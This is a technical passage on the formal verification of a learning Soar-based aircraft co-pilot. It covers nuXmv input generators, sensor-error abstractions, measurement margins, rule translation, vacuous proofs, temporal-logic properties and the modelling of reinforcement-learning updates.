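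Some mode limits are assumptions about what people do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed that the pilot orders an aborted landing only during the landing phase, and suggested that the display could enforce this by greying out the option at other times. Such a limit is easier to justify than most because the engineer can build it into the interface, but it still relies on the aircraft reporting the correct mode. In their design, a weight-on-wheels sensor determines when the landing is complete, so a fault in that sensor could leave the option available on the ground or remove it in the air. To cover such faults, the generator needs separate variables for the actual and reported modes.

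### The pilot's answer

In the first version of the co-pilot, the model of the pilot included a strict rule. The pilot agrees or disagrees about a sensor exactly when the agent judged that sensor unreliable one step earlier. In the illustrative code, with `warning` as a variable of the agent, the rule is:

```
TRANS
  next(pilot) != none <-> warning;
```

The rule excludes missing, late and unrequested responses. Replacing `<->` with `->` permits missing responses but still excludes late and unrequested ones. Removing the rule permits all three. Davis reports that the project analysed a delayed response as a fault.

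Late answers matter more in the later model by Ganeriwala and colleagues, because it has a single answer about the sensor in use, whereas the first version had a separate answer for each sensor. If the co-pilot switches from GPS to Lidar before an answer arrives, it could treat an "agree" about the GPS as an answer about the Lidar. A generator that leaves the answer unconstrained includes this sequence.

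For some properties, the engineer needs to assume that the pilot answers sooner or later. `JUSTICE pilot != none` looks suitable, but it requires infinitely many answers on every run. If the pilot can answer only after a warning, the assumption therefore excludes every flight on which the sensors stop causing warnings. A compassion constraint avoids this:

```
COMPASSION (warning, pilot != none);
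```

A compassion constraint requires infinitely many answers only on runs with infinitely many warnings. According to Bozzano and colleagues, a model with compassion constraints must not contain input variables, and nuXmv does not check this. This is another reason to use state variables for the generator.

### Counting the inputs

As *nuXmv introduction* (2020) notes, a model's state space is the Cartesian product of the sets of values its variables can take, so the number of possible inputs is also a product. If each sensor supplies only its range, three sensors with four ranges each give 4³ = 64 combinations. With three possible answers and five modes, the generator chooses among 64 × 3 × 5 = 960 combinations at each step. A separate answer for each sensor would give 3³ = 27 combinations of answers instead of 3, raising the total to 8,640.

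Coding each sensor's error as one of four ranges instead of one of thirteen values reduces the number of sensor combinations from 13³ = 2,197 to 4³ = 64, and the number of inputs from 32,955 to 960. To do this, the engineer replaces `err` with a variable whose values are the four ranges.

Encoding sensor errors as ranges loses no information needed for verification if the agent's decisions and the property being verified depend only on the ranges, and if any error can follow any other. Every sequence of ranges then corresponds to at least one sequence of errors, and the agent responds identically to all error sequences that correspond to the same sequence of ranges.

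The coarser coding is less exact when the error can change only by a limited amount per step. An inertial error that changes by at most 2 per step can move only to a neighbouring range, so the engineer might allow the model to move one range per step. In the coarse model, the error can then get from Normal to Safety in three steps, but the actual error needs at least four. The coarse model therefore over-approximates the error's behaviour, and a requirement that gives the agent four steps to prepare would fail with a spurious counterexample.

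The coarser coding also hides mistakes at the boundaries. If an agent's rule tests for an error greater than 9 when it should test for 9 or more, a generator that supplies only "Level 2" cannot reveal the mistake. The co-pilot's throttle rule contained a mistake of this kind. The coarser coding also makes it harder to change a threshold, or to lower it during landing, because the model no longer records where an error falls within its range.

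The saving matters little for a symbolic model checker such as NuSMV, which easily handled the inspection drone's much larger table. It matters more for tools that store states one by one, or when the model also contains learned values, which multiply the number of states further. A sensible approach is to keep the 13 values for checking the thresholds and use the ranges for other checks.

Suppose each sensor's error is the difference between its reading and the nearest other reading. The two sensors with the closest readings then have the same error, and the third has an error at least as large. All three sensors can share a range in 4 ways. Otherwise, two share a range and the third is in a higher one, which can happen in 18 ways (6 pairs of ranges times 3 choices of the third sensor). Only 22 of the 64 combinations are therefore possible. The free generator also allows the GPS to be Normal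 while both other sensors are in Level 2, which could happen only if the program that compares the sensors gave a wrong result. The engineer has to decide whether the proof should cover such faults.

### Margins for measurement error

A requirement usually concerns a sensor's true error, but the agent has only a measured value. Suppose the agent must warn whenever the true GPS error is 12 or more, and the measured error differs from the true error by at most 2. A true error of 12 can then be measured as 10, so the agent has to warn when it measures 10. A true error of 8 can also be measured as 10, so the agent may warn when the true error is only 8.

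```
VAR
  true_err : 0..12;
  measured : 0..14;
INVAR
  measured <= true_err + 2 & measured >= true_err - 2;
DEFINE
  warn := measured >= 10;
INVARSPEC true_err >= 12 -> warn;
INVARSPEC warn -> true_err >= 12;
```

The model checker proves the first property and refutes the second with a counterexample, such as a true error of 8 measured as 10. In general, if the agent must warn at a true error of T and the measurement is off by at most d, the threshold can be no higher than T − d. At that threshold, unnecessary warnings can occur at true errors as low as T − 2d. A higher threshold would reduce unnecessary warnings, but the agent would miss some necessary ones.

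In the generator, the Safety range would therefore have to start at a measured error of 10 instead of 12, which would reduce Level 2 from three values to one. If the measurement could be off by 3, Safety would start at 9 and Level 2 would disappear, so less accurate measurements leave less room for the pilot's preferences.

A delay requires a further margin. Suppose the warning appears one step after the measurement, and the true error can grow by 2 in that time. For the warning to be displayed when the error reaches 12, the agent has to react to a true error of 10, which it may measure as 8. Unnecessary warnings can now begin at a true error of 6. If the GPS error can jump from 0 to 12 in one step, no useful threshold is low enough, so the requirement has to allow the agent a step to respond.

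### Errors shared by several sensors

The co-pilot cannot measure a sensor's true error because it receives only the differences between the sensors' position estimates. If it compares the GPS with a Lidar whose estimate is wrong by at most 2, the difference is within 2 of the GPS's true error. The margin of 2 in the example above therefore depends on the assumption that the Lidar's error is at most 2.

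That assumption fails when the Lidar and the inertial unit drift together. Suppose both place the aircraft 12 units too far east, while the GPS is right. The GPS position then differs from each of the others by 12 units, and the other two match. The differences would be identical if the GPS were 12 units too far west and the others were right, so no rule that uses only these three positions can distinguish the two situations. The co-pilot would judge the accurate GPS unreliable and, if the pilot agreed, switch to a sensor that is wrong by 12 units. If all three sensors drifted by the same amount, the differences would be zero and no warning would appear.

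Shared drift is plausible when one sensor helps correct another. Aircraft often use GPS positions to correct an inertial unit's accumulated error. If the GPS drifts slowly, the inertial unit may drift with it, and the Lidar would then look faulty.

A generator with one error per sensor, measured from the other sensors, cannot represent the difference between these situations. To examine them, the engineer needs variables for each sensor's true offset, with a sign for its direction, and has to calculate the differences from those:

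```
VAR
  gps_off   : -12..12;
  lidar_off : -12..12;
  imu_off   : -12..12;
DEFINE
  gps_seen := min(abs(gps_off - lidar_off),
                  abs(gps_off - imu_off));
```

The variable `gps_seen` is the error that the agent receives for the GPS. With free offsets, the model checker refutes the property that a large `gps_seen` always means a large GPS error, and shared drift is one possible counterexample. The offsets alone have 25³ = 15,625 combinations, and a model of horizontal position would need a second coordinate for each sensor. The simpler generator is therefore better for properties about how the agent responds to the errors it receives.

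Ganeriwala and colleagues assume that the Lidar and the inertial unit are more reliable than the GPS in their scenario, though they acknowledge that both can be wrong. This makes it reasonable to blame the GPS when the other two disagree with it. But the assumption is too vague for a proof, because it would hold even if the Lidar had an error of 10 and the GPS an error of 11. The rule for judging reliability also treats all three sensors alike, so it would mark the Lidar as unreliable if the GPS and the inertial unit agreed with each other but not with the Lidar.

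A proof needs numerical assumptions, such as that at most one sensor is faulty at a time and that a working sensor's position reading is off by at most 2. Two working sensors then differ by at most 4, which is within the Normal range outside landing, so the co-pilot does not identify either as faulty. A faulty sensor with a true error of 8 or more differs from both working sensors by at least 6, which is always outside the Normal range. If the true error is 7, the difference may be only 5, and the fault may go unnoticed.

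During landing, the Normal range ends at 2, so two working sensors that differ by 4 would be in Level 1. The lower thresholds could cause warnings when no sensor is faulty. To avoid this, the engineer would have to raise the thresholds again or use more accurate sensors. A safety assessment also has to support the assumption of a single fault by showing that no common cause, such as a shared map or a correction from another sensor, can disturb two sensors at once.

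## Translating the agent and checking it

An input generator describes only the agent's surroundings, so a proof also needs the agent's program in the model checker's language. For the co-pilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a translator that reads Soar rules and produces a nuXmv model. An automatic translator lets engineers repeat the proof whenever they change a rule, but a mistake in the translator can invalidate every result.

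### From a Soar rule to a nuXmv transition

In slightly condensed form, the co-pilot's take-off rule is:

```
sp {propose*takeoff
   (state <s> ^name takeoff
              ^flight-mode vertical
              ^io.input-link.flightdata.throttle < 0.9)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name takeoff)}
```

The lines above the arrow are conditions, and the lines below it propose the operator "takeoff". The symbol `<s>` stands for the current state and `<o>` for the proposed operator. The plus sign marks the operator as acceptable, which means Soar may select it.

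The translator first expands this shorthand and collects the variables, which here are the state's name, the flight mode, the throttle and the operator's name. Soar doesn't declare types, so the translator must infer from all the rules whether a variable is an integer, a real number or a symbol. A symbolic variable's possible values are those that appear in the rules. If one rule mentions vertical flight and another horizontal flight, the flight mode can take those two values.

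This method can restrict the environment model by accident. For example, if no rule mentions a pilot who hasn't answered, the pilot's decision will have only the values "agree" and "disagree", and no input generator will be able to produce a missing answer. The engineer should compare each list of values with everything the real interface can send.

The translator then turns the rule's conditions into a guard and its action into a new value for the next step. With shorter variable names, the result is:

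```
VAR
  phase : {start, run};
TRANS
  next(operator_name) = case
    phase = run & state_name = takeoff &
    flight_mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
    TRUE                                    : operator_name;
  esac;
```

If the guard is true, the operator's name becomes "takeoff" at the next step. Otherwise it stays the same.

The variable `phase` reproduces Soar's cycle of selecting an operator and then applying it. In the start phase, the model tests every rule's conditions and enters the run phase if a rule is ready. In the run phase, it applies the selected rule.

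The guard tests the conditions again in the run phase, so the input generator should keep the inputs constant between the two phases. Otherwise the throttle could be 0.85 when the model selects the take-off rule and 0.95 in the run phase, and nothing would happen. The real agent can't behave this way because it reads its inputs once per cycle.

### Rules that compete

Several rules may be ready at once. Because the order of lines in a `case` expression matters, the translator lists rules with a priority before the others. It has only these two levels.

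When Soar cannot settle a choice, it creates a substate, a situation its tutorial calls a "tie impasse". The nuXmv model has no ties because the higher line always takes precedence.

If diagnosing the GPS and preparing to land are tied, the real agent might make no progress, while the model continues with the operator listed first. The model then lacks a behaviour of the real agent, so it isn't an over-approximation, and even a safety proof may not apply to the aircraft.

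The engineer can rule out this problem by proving that the conditions of any two operators with the same priority never hold at the same time. If Soar is meant to choose freely between two such operators, the `case` expression can return both as a set, which makes the choice nondeterministic. Learned preferences need different treatment because they change during the flight.

Recorded runs provide another check on the translator. *nuXmv debugging models* (Magnago, 2020) lists a command that tests whether a stored run is possible in a model. An engineer could record the Soar agent in the flight simulator and test whether the translated model can reproduce each recording. If it can't, the model is missing a real behaviour.

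Such a comparison could, for example, reveal delays. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the agent repeated commands because the Java program that carried them out took time to respond. They fixed this by storing a copy of each command and blocking repeats until the command took effect. A model in which every command takes effect at the next step would not contain the original fault.

### Contracts for the agent and the pilot

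The nuXmv model covers the agent, but many safety requirements concern the agent and the pilot together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore use contracts to split the proof. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

The project described the aircraft's components in AADL, a language for the architecture of embedded systems, and checked their contracts with an extension called AGREE. Loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)* describes the method as compositional because it proves properties of one layer of a system from the properties of the components below it. The proof relies only on the components' contracts, not their code.

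For the co-pilot, the argument has the following parts:

- AGREE shows that the team is safe if the agent and the pilot both fulfil their contracts.
- nuXmv shows that the translated agent fulfils its contract.
- Tests with people in a simulator, and restrictions built into the display, support the pilot's contract, which nobody can prove.

One of the nine team properties they proved is that an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. This follows from the contracts. Suppose the GPS is in use and was already unreliable one step ago, when the Lidar was reliable and the agent recommended it. The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer at the present step, and the agent's contract requires the agent to switch to the Lidar if the pilot agrees. The GPS can therefore still be in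 use only if the pilot disagreed.

The combined proof holds only if nuXmv proves everything that AGREE assumes about the agent. In the 2021 project, the team checked the closest equivalent of each requirement rather than an exact match. They had developed the architecture model and the Soar agent in parallel, and the agent had no variable for a recommended sensor. AGREE's contracts also refer to earlier values of variables, which the team found awkward to express in nuXmv.

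A proof may be too weak if the property it covers only approximates the original one. The AGREE contract required the replacement sensor to be reliable, but the Soar agent didn't check this before recommending a switch. The team noticed this mismatch while mapping the contract to nuXmv. If they had checked only a weaker property about the pilot's agreement, the checks in both tools could have passed even though the agent could switch to a faulty sensor.

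### Results of the 2021 checks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 50 queries in nuXmv:

| Scenario | Queries | Fewest steps in a query | Most steps in a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sensor | 24 | 6 | 67 |
| Aborted landing | 26 | 44 | 140 |

The aborted-landing queries probably needed more steps because the aircraft has to reach the landing phase before the pilot can abort.

The architecture analysis and the nuXmv checks together led to nine findings:

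| Type | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent design | 5 | No rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; a missing case of equality in the throttle rule; no response to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing; no reset of the abort command after use; no check that a replacement sensor is reliable |
| Requirements | 2 | Misplaced parentheses in the choice of a recommended sensor; selection of a landing option one step too late |
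| Translation | 2 | Unnecessary translation of Soar's "superstate" variable; integer types for variables that hold real numbers |

The translator reads only Soar rules, so any decision made in Java belongs to the environment, and the proof about the agent doesn't cover it. The agent's program lacked the rule for the pilot's answer because the Java interface was handling the answer. The comparison of sensor errors was also in Java until the team moved it into Soar.

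The list is good evidence that the method finds mistakes, including mistakes in the requirements, but weaker evidence that few remain. Two of the nine errors came from the translator, and the team noticed the typing error because its effects were obvious. A translation error that affected a single rule could be much harder to notice.

### Vacuous proofs

The typing error is the air-brake mistake that let false properties pass. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't explain how, but the style of the translated code suggests a mechanism. Suppose the air brake is declared as an integer and a rule sets it to 0.5. The constraint `next(air_brake) = 0.5` then has no solution, so a run that reaches this rule can't continue. If every run eventually reaches the rule, the model has no infinite runs, and every temporal property passes. nuXmv would have reported an error for an `ASSIGN` statement, but the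 translator produced `TRANS` constraints.

Vacuous proofs are also common outside aviation. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In the laboratory's experience, each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

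The simplest of several tests for errors in the model is to check a property that is plainly false, such as "the altitude never changes". If the property passes, the engineer shouldn't trust any other result from that model.

A second test checks for states with no successor. NuSMV's *Check for Transition Relation Totality* recommends this for models that use `TRANS` or `INVAR`, which includes the translator's output. Finite models can also be checked by running the same property through two nuXmv methods, one based on decision diagrams and the other on bounded model checking. If the results disagree, the model probably has a state with no successor. Bozzano and colleagues give an example in which the first method proves a property because it covers only infinite runs, while the second refutes it with a run that stops after one state.

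The number of reachable states can also reveal a problem in the model. In Magnago's example, two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. The model has 54 states, but only 6 are reachable, and in all of them both processes are still at their starting point. When the resource is free and the start signal arrives, both processes try to claim it at once. Each requires a different next value for the same variable, so no transition is possible. The safety property holds only because neither process ever uses the resource.

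Dead ends and state counts concern the whole model. To test a single property, the engineer can replace part of its formula and repeat the proof. Replacing "F warning" with "false" in G(GPS error → F warning) gives the same check as before, that GPS errors never occur. This method also works for formulas without an obvious "if" part, as long as the replacement makes the formula harder to satisfy.

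### The "until" property

The property about changing sensors, as printed by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, has the following form. Here `error_over_limit` stands for the agent's selection of any of three operators, one for each sensor:

```
LTLSPEC sensor_to_use = nil U
        (pilot_decision = agree & error_over_limit)
```

The agent may not choose a replacement sensor until the pilot has agreed and a sensor is in error. Because "until" also requires this moment to arrive, a genuine proof needs an input template that forces three things on every run:

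- At least one sensor's error exceeds its limit.
- The error lasts long enough for the agent to select the corresponding operator.
- The pilot agrees while that operator is selected.

The template must therefore exclude flights with no faults, flights with only brief faults, and flights on which the pilot rejects every warning. All three are ordinary, and the rule about the pilot's agreement matters most when the pilot refuses to agree.

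The property also stops applying after the pilot first agrees to a change, because nuXmv evaluates it from the start of the run and one agreement satisfies it whatever happens later. The agent could switch from GPS to Lidar with permission and then to the inertial unit without asking, and the property would still hold.

An invariant avoids both problems:

```
INVARSPEC next(sensor_to_use) != sensor_to_use ->
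          pilot_decision = agree & error_over_limit;
```

The invariant requires agreement before every change and holds on flights with no changes. Bozzano and colleagues note that invariants may contain `next()`, which lets them directly compare old and new values. nuXmv ignores fairness assumptions when it checks invariants, so the proof can't depend on an assumption that faults or answers eventually occur.

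The invariant assumes that the change comes one step after the agreement. If the agent takes longer, the model has to store the agreement until the change. The engineer should also confirm that the agent can change sensors in the model, since an agent that never does would satisfy the invariant.

### A property that is too easy to satisfy

For abnormal situations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the pattern F(X p → q), which they describe as "next p leads to q". Here X p means that p holds at the next step. However, F only requires the implication to be true at one or more steps, and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. The formula therefore fails only if p holds at every step after the first and q never holds.

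In one of their examples, p means that a counter for detecting the transition to Lidar is at most 5, and q means that the Lidar is the sensor to use. The intention seems to be that the agent switches to the Lidar within five steps. But if the agent never switches and the counter rises to 6, p is false, so the property holds even though the agent missed the deadline.

A formula closer to the apparent intention uses a time limit:

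G((GPS error over limit ∧ pilot agrees) → F[0,5] sensor to use = Lidar)

The operator F[0,5] requires the event to happen within the next five steps, and G applies this requirement every time the pilot agrees.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies formulas that are vacuous in every system, meaning that a simpler formula would always be equivalent. The pattern F(X p → q) isn't necessarily vacuous in this sense, because it excludes a few runs, so analyzing the formula alone could miss the problem. Replacing q with "false" in the co-pilot model would be more informative. If nuXmv still proved the property, the counter would exceed 5 on every run, and the proof would be no evidence that the agent ever uses the Lidar.

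### The pilot who does not respond

Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the assumption that the pilot always answers by modeling the pilot's silence as a fault in AMASE, a tool that adds component faults to AGREE models.

The fault violated two requirements. One was that the pilot always answers, which fails by definition. The other was the rule about when an unreliable sensor may stay in use. AMASE produced this counterexample:

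| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Sensor 1's error range | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Agent's assessment of Sensor 1 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Sensor 1 reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
| Requirement | Holds | Fails |

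At the first step, the pilot doesn't have to answer yet, and the requirement holds because Sensor 1 has only just become unreliable. (The "one step earlier" entries for this step are starting values set by convention.) At the second step, none of the permitted reasons for keeping the sensor applies, but the agent keeps Sensor 1 because its contract allows a change only after the pilot agrees.

The agent can follow its contract perfectly and still leave the aircraft on an unreliable sensor, because a busy pilot may well overlook its warning. A proof about the agent alone would not reveal this problem, since it doesn't cover the pilot's behaviour. The nuXmv model represents that behaviour with a constraint linking the pilot's answers to the agent's warnings. This constraint is an assumption and needs the same scrutiny as a limit on a sensor's error.

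The counterexample covers only two steps, so it doesn't show how long the bad sensor would stay in use. The agent's automatic switch after five seconds of silence from the pilot may not help, because it requires an error "within a safety threshold". Ganeriwala and colleagues use almost the same phrase for errors large enough to require a warning every time. If the phrase means the same here, the agent switches automatically only in the Safety range, and a silent pilot could leave the aircraft on a sensor with a Level 1 or Level 2 error indefinitely. If it means an error below the threshold, the agent would switch for Level 1 and Level 2 errors but not for the largest ones.

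The designers would have to choose in order to write a formal requirement. For example, they could require that after five seconds of silence the agent uses a reliable sensor if one is available, whatever the error range. The input generator should then allow the pilot to stay silent for any length of time, and the model needs a timer for the five seconds. The requirement should also cover silence that the agent causes by learning not to warn, since a pilot who receives no warning has nothing to answer.

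## Representing learning in the model

A learning agent's choices depend on its rules and on its learned values, the numbers that it adjusts from rewards. A verifier can represent these values in three ways:

| Representation | What a proof covers | Cost | When to repeat the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen values: the model contains the values recorded after training | The agent as it was when training stopped | Little more than for an agent that doesn't learn | After any learning that could change the agent's choices |
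| Arbitrary-value abstraction: each value can be any number in its permitted range | The agent, whatever it has learned | Few extra states, but properties that depend on what the agent learned will fail | After a change to the fixed rules or the type of learning |
| Update rule: the model recalculates the values after each reward | The agent while it learns | Many extra states, because the model has to store every value | After a change to the update rule, its parameters or the assumptions about rewards |

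### What the co-pilot learns

In Ganeriwala and colleagues' co-pilot, fixed rules forbid warnings in the Normal range and require them in the Safety range. At Level 1 and Level 2, the agent learns whether to warn or stay silent, separately for each of the three sensors. Each option at each level has its own learned value, which gives four values per sensor and twelve in total. The display shows the pilot these values as scores, along with a severity bar that is red where the agent would warn and green where it would not.

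The researchers trained the agent with random sensor errors. The scripted pilot, who wanted warnings from Level 2 upwards, gave it rewards of +1 or −1. They report that the agent learned the pilot's preferences.

However, their paper also contains a table of pilot preferences that doesn't match the scripted pilot:

| Source of the preference | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pilot | Do not warn | Warn |
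| Table, GPS | Warn | Do not warn |
| Table, Lidar | Warn | Warn |
| Table, inertial unit | Do not warn | Do not warn |

For the GPS, the two pilots disagree at both levels. The scores the paper quotes don't show which preferences the agent learned. Warning about a low Lidar error has a score of −1.00, which fits the scripted pilot but not the table. Warning about a low inertial error has a score of 0.95, which fits neither. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that rewards change the agent's choices, but weaker evidence that it learns what a particular pilot wants.

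The training also differed from a real flight in its rewards. In the design, the agent receives a positive reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a negative one when the pilot rejects it. In training, the scripted pilot also scored the agent's decisions to stay silent, which a real pilot might never do.

### Frozen values

After training, an engineer freezes the co-pilot by copying the twelve values into the model as constants. The model checker can then prove specific statements, for example that the agent warns about a GPS error of 9.

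An agent whose learned values are frozen can still choose different actions in the same state. Boltzmann selection, one of the methods Ganeriwala and colleagues tried, chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's learned value and T is the temperature setting. If warning has a value of 0.9 and silence has −0.9, an agent with a temperature of 1 still stays silent about 14% of the time. The frozen agent should therefore always choose the action with the higher value, or the model should allow both actions.

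If the agent always chooses the higher value, only the order of the two values matters. Three sensors with two levels each give six yes-or-no choices, or 64 possible combinations. An engineer could check all of them before the first flight, so any combination the agent later learned would already have been verified.

Even so, these 64 proofs would not cover a change from one combination to another during a flight. Suppose a warning must stay on the display until the pilot answers or the error changes range. An agent that always warns about Level 2 GPS errors meets this requirement, and so does one that never warns about them. But an agent that switches from always warning to never warning while such a warning is displayed violates it.

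Soar can also learn new rules through chunking, which turns the result of a choice settled in a substate into a rule that settles similar choices directly in future. *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, 2021) applies chunking to a drone that can lose radio contact with its ground station. The drone waits for a set time and returns to base if the link is still down. The wait is one minute over populated areas and eight minutes over lightly populated ones, but the one-minute instruction also covers lightly populated areas, so the two can conflict. The agent learned additional timers of two and four minutes, and a rule for preferring the two-minute timer. The researchers attribute this preference to the drone's uncertainty about where populated areas begin, since a shorter timer makes it check more often.

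They then translated the agent, including its learned rules, into the language of Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (transition systems with clocks). They verified six requirements. Five concerned the drone's responses to a lost link, and the sixth was that learned rules must resolve any tie between operators. Uppaal took an average of 1.2 seconds to check that a tie occurs and 20.9 seconds to check that the agent resolves it with the best learned solution.

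The main safety limit on the drone's learning was that the drone must not fly over a populated area for more than a minute without a link. None of the six requirements states this limit. The closest one requires the agent to command a turn if the one-minute timer has expired over a populated area, but it does not limit how long the drone then takes to leave the area.

*Assuring Intelligent Systems* (Carvalho, Bhattacharyya et al., 2021) also applies this approach to a drone with a lost link, and proves that the translation from Soar to timed automata is correct. Such a proof addresses a weakness of the co-pilot's nuXmv translator, which caused two of the nine errors the project found. The paper describes the approach as independent of the learning mechanism because it examines the learned rules, not the process that produced them. The approach therefore needs a new proof whenever the agent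 learns another rule. If each proof took 20 seconds, a co-pilot that waits only five seconds for its pilot would have to keep using its old rules until the proof finished.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) tried to make repeated verification fast enough for agents that learn during operation. The agents' plans are finite-state automata, and learning makes small changes to a plan's transitions or to the conditions on them. After each change, the agent verifies the plan again. If a property fails, the agent uses the counterexample to repair the plan or choose a different change.

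Gordon proved that some types of change always preserve certain classes of property, so the agent can skip the check. For the others, Gordon developed algorithms that limit the new check to part of the plan. In the largest reported gain, one algorithm ran about half a billion times faster than standard verification.

Gordon's example of a rover that delivers samples to a lander can illustrate why some changes are safe. Suppose the rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting data to Earth. Deleting a transition from the rover's plan can't violate this requirement, because every run of the new plan was already a run of the old one. Adding a transition might violate it. But if deletion leaves a state with no transitions, the rover would halt there.

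### Arbitrary learned values

The co-pilot's rewards change only numbers, so a property that holds for all possible numbers never needs a new proof after learning. The two fixed rules have this form. In the illustrative model, with `gps.range` as the error range of the GPS, the agent's decision is:

```
VAR
  learned_choice : boolean;
DEFINE
  gps_warning := case
    gps.range = Normal : FALSE;
    gps.range = Safety : TRUE;
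    TRUE               : learned_choice;
  esac;
INVARSPEC gps.range = Normal -> !gps_warning;
INVARSPEC gps.range = Safety -> gps_warning;
```

The variable `learned_choice` replaces the four learned values for the GPS, since they affect only whether the agent warns or stays silent. Because the code doesn't assign it a value, it can be true or false at every step. The model therefore covers every set of learned values, every result of Boltzmann selection and any change in the agent's preferences during the flight.

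The first property could fail only in a state with a Normal error and a warning. When the error is Normal, the `case` expression returns `FALSE` at its first line and never reaches `learned_choice`. When the error is in the Safety range, it returns `TRUE` at its second line. Both properties therefore hold whatever the agent has learned.

The abstraction also works for an agent that learns a single warning threshold. If the threshold can be any whole number from 6 to 12, an error below 6 never causes a warning and an error of 12 always does. Such an agent could not learn the GPS preferences in the table, because if it warned about an error of 6, it would also warn about an error of 9.

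The proof applies to the real agent only if the agent's fixed rules also take priority over its learned values. According to Neogi and colleagues, Soar first looks for operators that a rule requires, then removes those that a rule prohibits or rejects, and then compares the rest by whether rules mark them as better, worse or best. Soar uses numeric values only after these stages, so a rule that requires a warning in the Safety range overrides any learned value. A proof that holds for arbitrary numeric values does not cover chunking, because chunking could create new rules that take part in the earlier stages.

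The project's AGREE model of the human-machine team similarly leaves the middle ranges open. Its guarantees require the agent to judge a sensor reliable in the Normal range and unreliable in the Safety range. Ganeriwala and colleagues left the learning algorithm out of this model, so AGREE's proofs about the team hold regardless of what the agent has learned, as long as it fulfils its contract.

Properties about the middle ranges often fail under the abstraction. For example, "the agent warns about every Level 2 error" fails because `learned_choice` can be false. This counterexample is realistic, since a pilot with the table's GPS preferences would teach the agent this behaviour. The property "if the agent warns at Level 1, it also warns at Level 2" fails for the same reason. A designer who wants this property would have to add another fixed rule.

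Another property that fails is "after the pilot has accepted ten Level 1 warnings in a row, the agent warns at Level 1". Its counterexample may be spurious, because the model does not connect the pilot's answers to the agent's later choices. To prove a property like this, the engineer has to model how the agent learns.

### The Soar update

Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the software's manual, describes two versions of the update. In the version called Sarsa, the new value of an action is:

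new Q = Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here Q is the old value, r is the reward, and Q′ is the value of the action that the agent chooses next. The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between Q and r + γQ′ that one update closes, and the discount rate γ is the weight given to Q′. The defaults are α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. In the manual's example, Q is 1.3, r is 1 and Q′ is 0.5, so the value rises by 0.3 × (1 + 0.45 − 1.3) = 0.045. Two rules contribute to this value, and Soar adds half of the change to each. The other version, Q-learning, uses the highest value among the next available actions, even if the agent chooses a different one.

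Sarsa's update uses the value of the next action, so Soar can't apply it until the agent makes its next learned choice. If the pilot rejects a GPS warning, the agent makes that choice with the old values and may repeat the warning. Soar then applies the update, which may make silence the better option. If the agent reconsiders its warnings continuously, the repeated warning could disappear before the pilot has answered it. The 64 separate proofs would not cover this switch from warning to silence, but a model of the update can include it.

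A model of the update can also show whether the agent could stop learning. One case to check is an agent that starts with all values at 0, always chooses the action with the higher value, and receives rewards only from the pilot's answers.

1. The agent warns about a Level 2 GPS error, and the pilot rejects the warning. The value of warning falls to 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3.
2. At the next Level 2 GPS error after the update, silence has the higher value, so the agent doesn't warn.
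3. The pilot has nothing to answer, so there is no reward, and the value of silence stays at 0.
4. The agent makes the same choice at every later Level 2 GPS error.

A single rejection could therefore end these warnings permanently, even if the pilot's preferences later changed. The scripted pilot would not reveal this problem, because it penalised the agent for staying silent when it should have warned. Boltzmann selection would make the agent warn occasionally, giving the pilot a chance to correct it.

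The update also determines the permitted range of the learned values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, values that start between −10 and 10 stay there. This is because the target r + γQ′ lies between −1 − 9 = −10 and 1 + 9 = 10, and the new value always lies between the old value and the target.

This range matters if a designer uses numbers for the fixed rules. For example, a fixed score of 5 for warning in the Safety range would not ensure a warning if silence could have a learned value of 6. The values could also exceed 10 if a reward stays in memory for several cycles, because, according to the manual, Soar doesn't delete a reward after counting it and so counts it again each cycle. The engineer should prove that the agent removes each reward after one cycle.

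### Linear arithmetic and rounding

With the default settings, the update becomes:

new Q = 0.7Q + 0.3r + 0.27Q′

This formula is linear because it multiplies each variable only by a constant, so it suits the linear arithmetic solvers that nuXmv can use. If the learning rate were a variable, the formula would contain the product αQ, which is not linear and is usually much harder to analyse. This could happen if the engineer wanted one proof to cover all learning rates, or if the rate fell during training. If the rate takes only a few values, a `case` expression with one line for each value keeps every line linear.

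The discount can also make the formula nonlinear. The fixed rules decide in the Normal and Safety ranges, so many cycles may pass between two learned choices. By default, Soar discounts the next value once more for each cycle in between, so after ten such cycles the factor is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. To avoid a variable exponent, the model can replace the discounted value with any number between 0 and 0.9Q′. The resulting formula is linear and over-approximates the real update.

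Linear arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the search will finish. If γ is 0 and every reward is 1, a value that starts at 0 becomes 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657, with more decimal places after each update. The model then has infinitely many states. An engineer can make it finite by storing the values in whole hundredths, but rounding changes the result. With a learning rate of 0.3 and rounding down, a value rising towards 100 behaves as follows:

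| Rewards received | Exact value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 65 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 82 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 96 |
| 11 | 98.0 | 97 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 97 |

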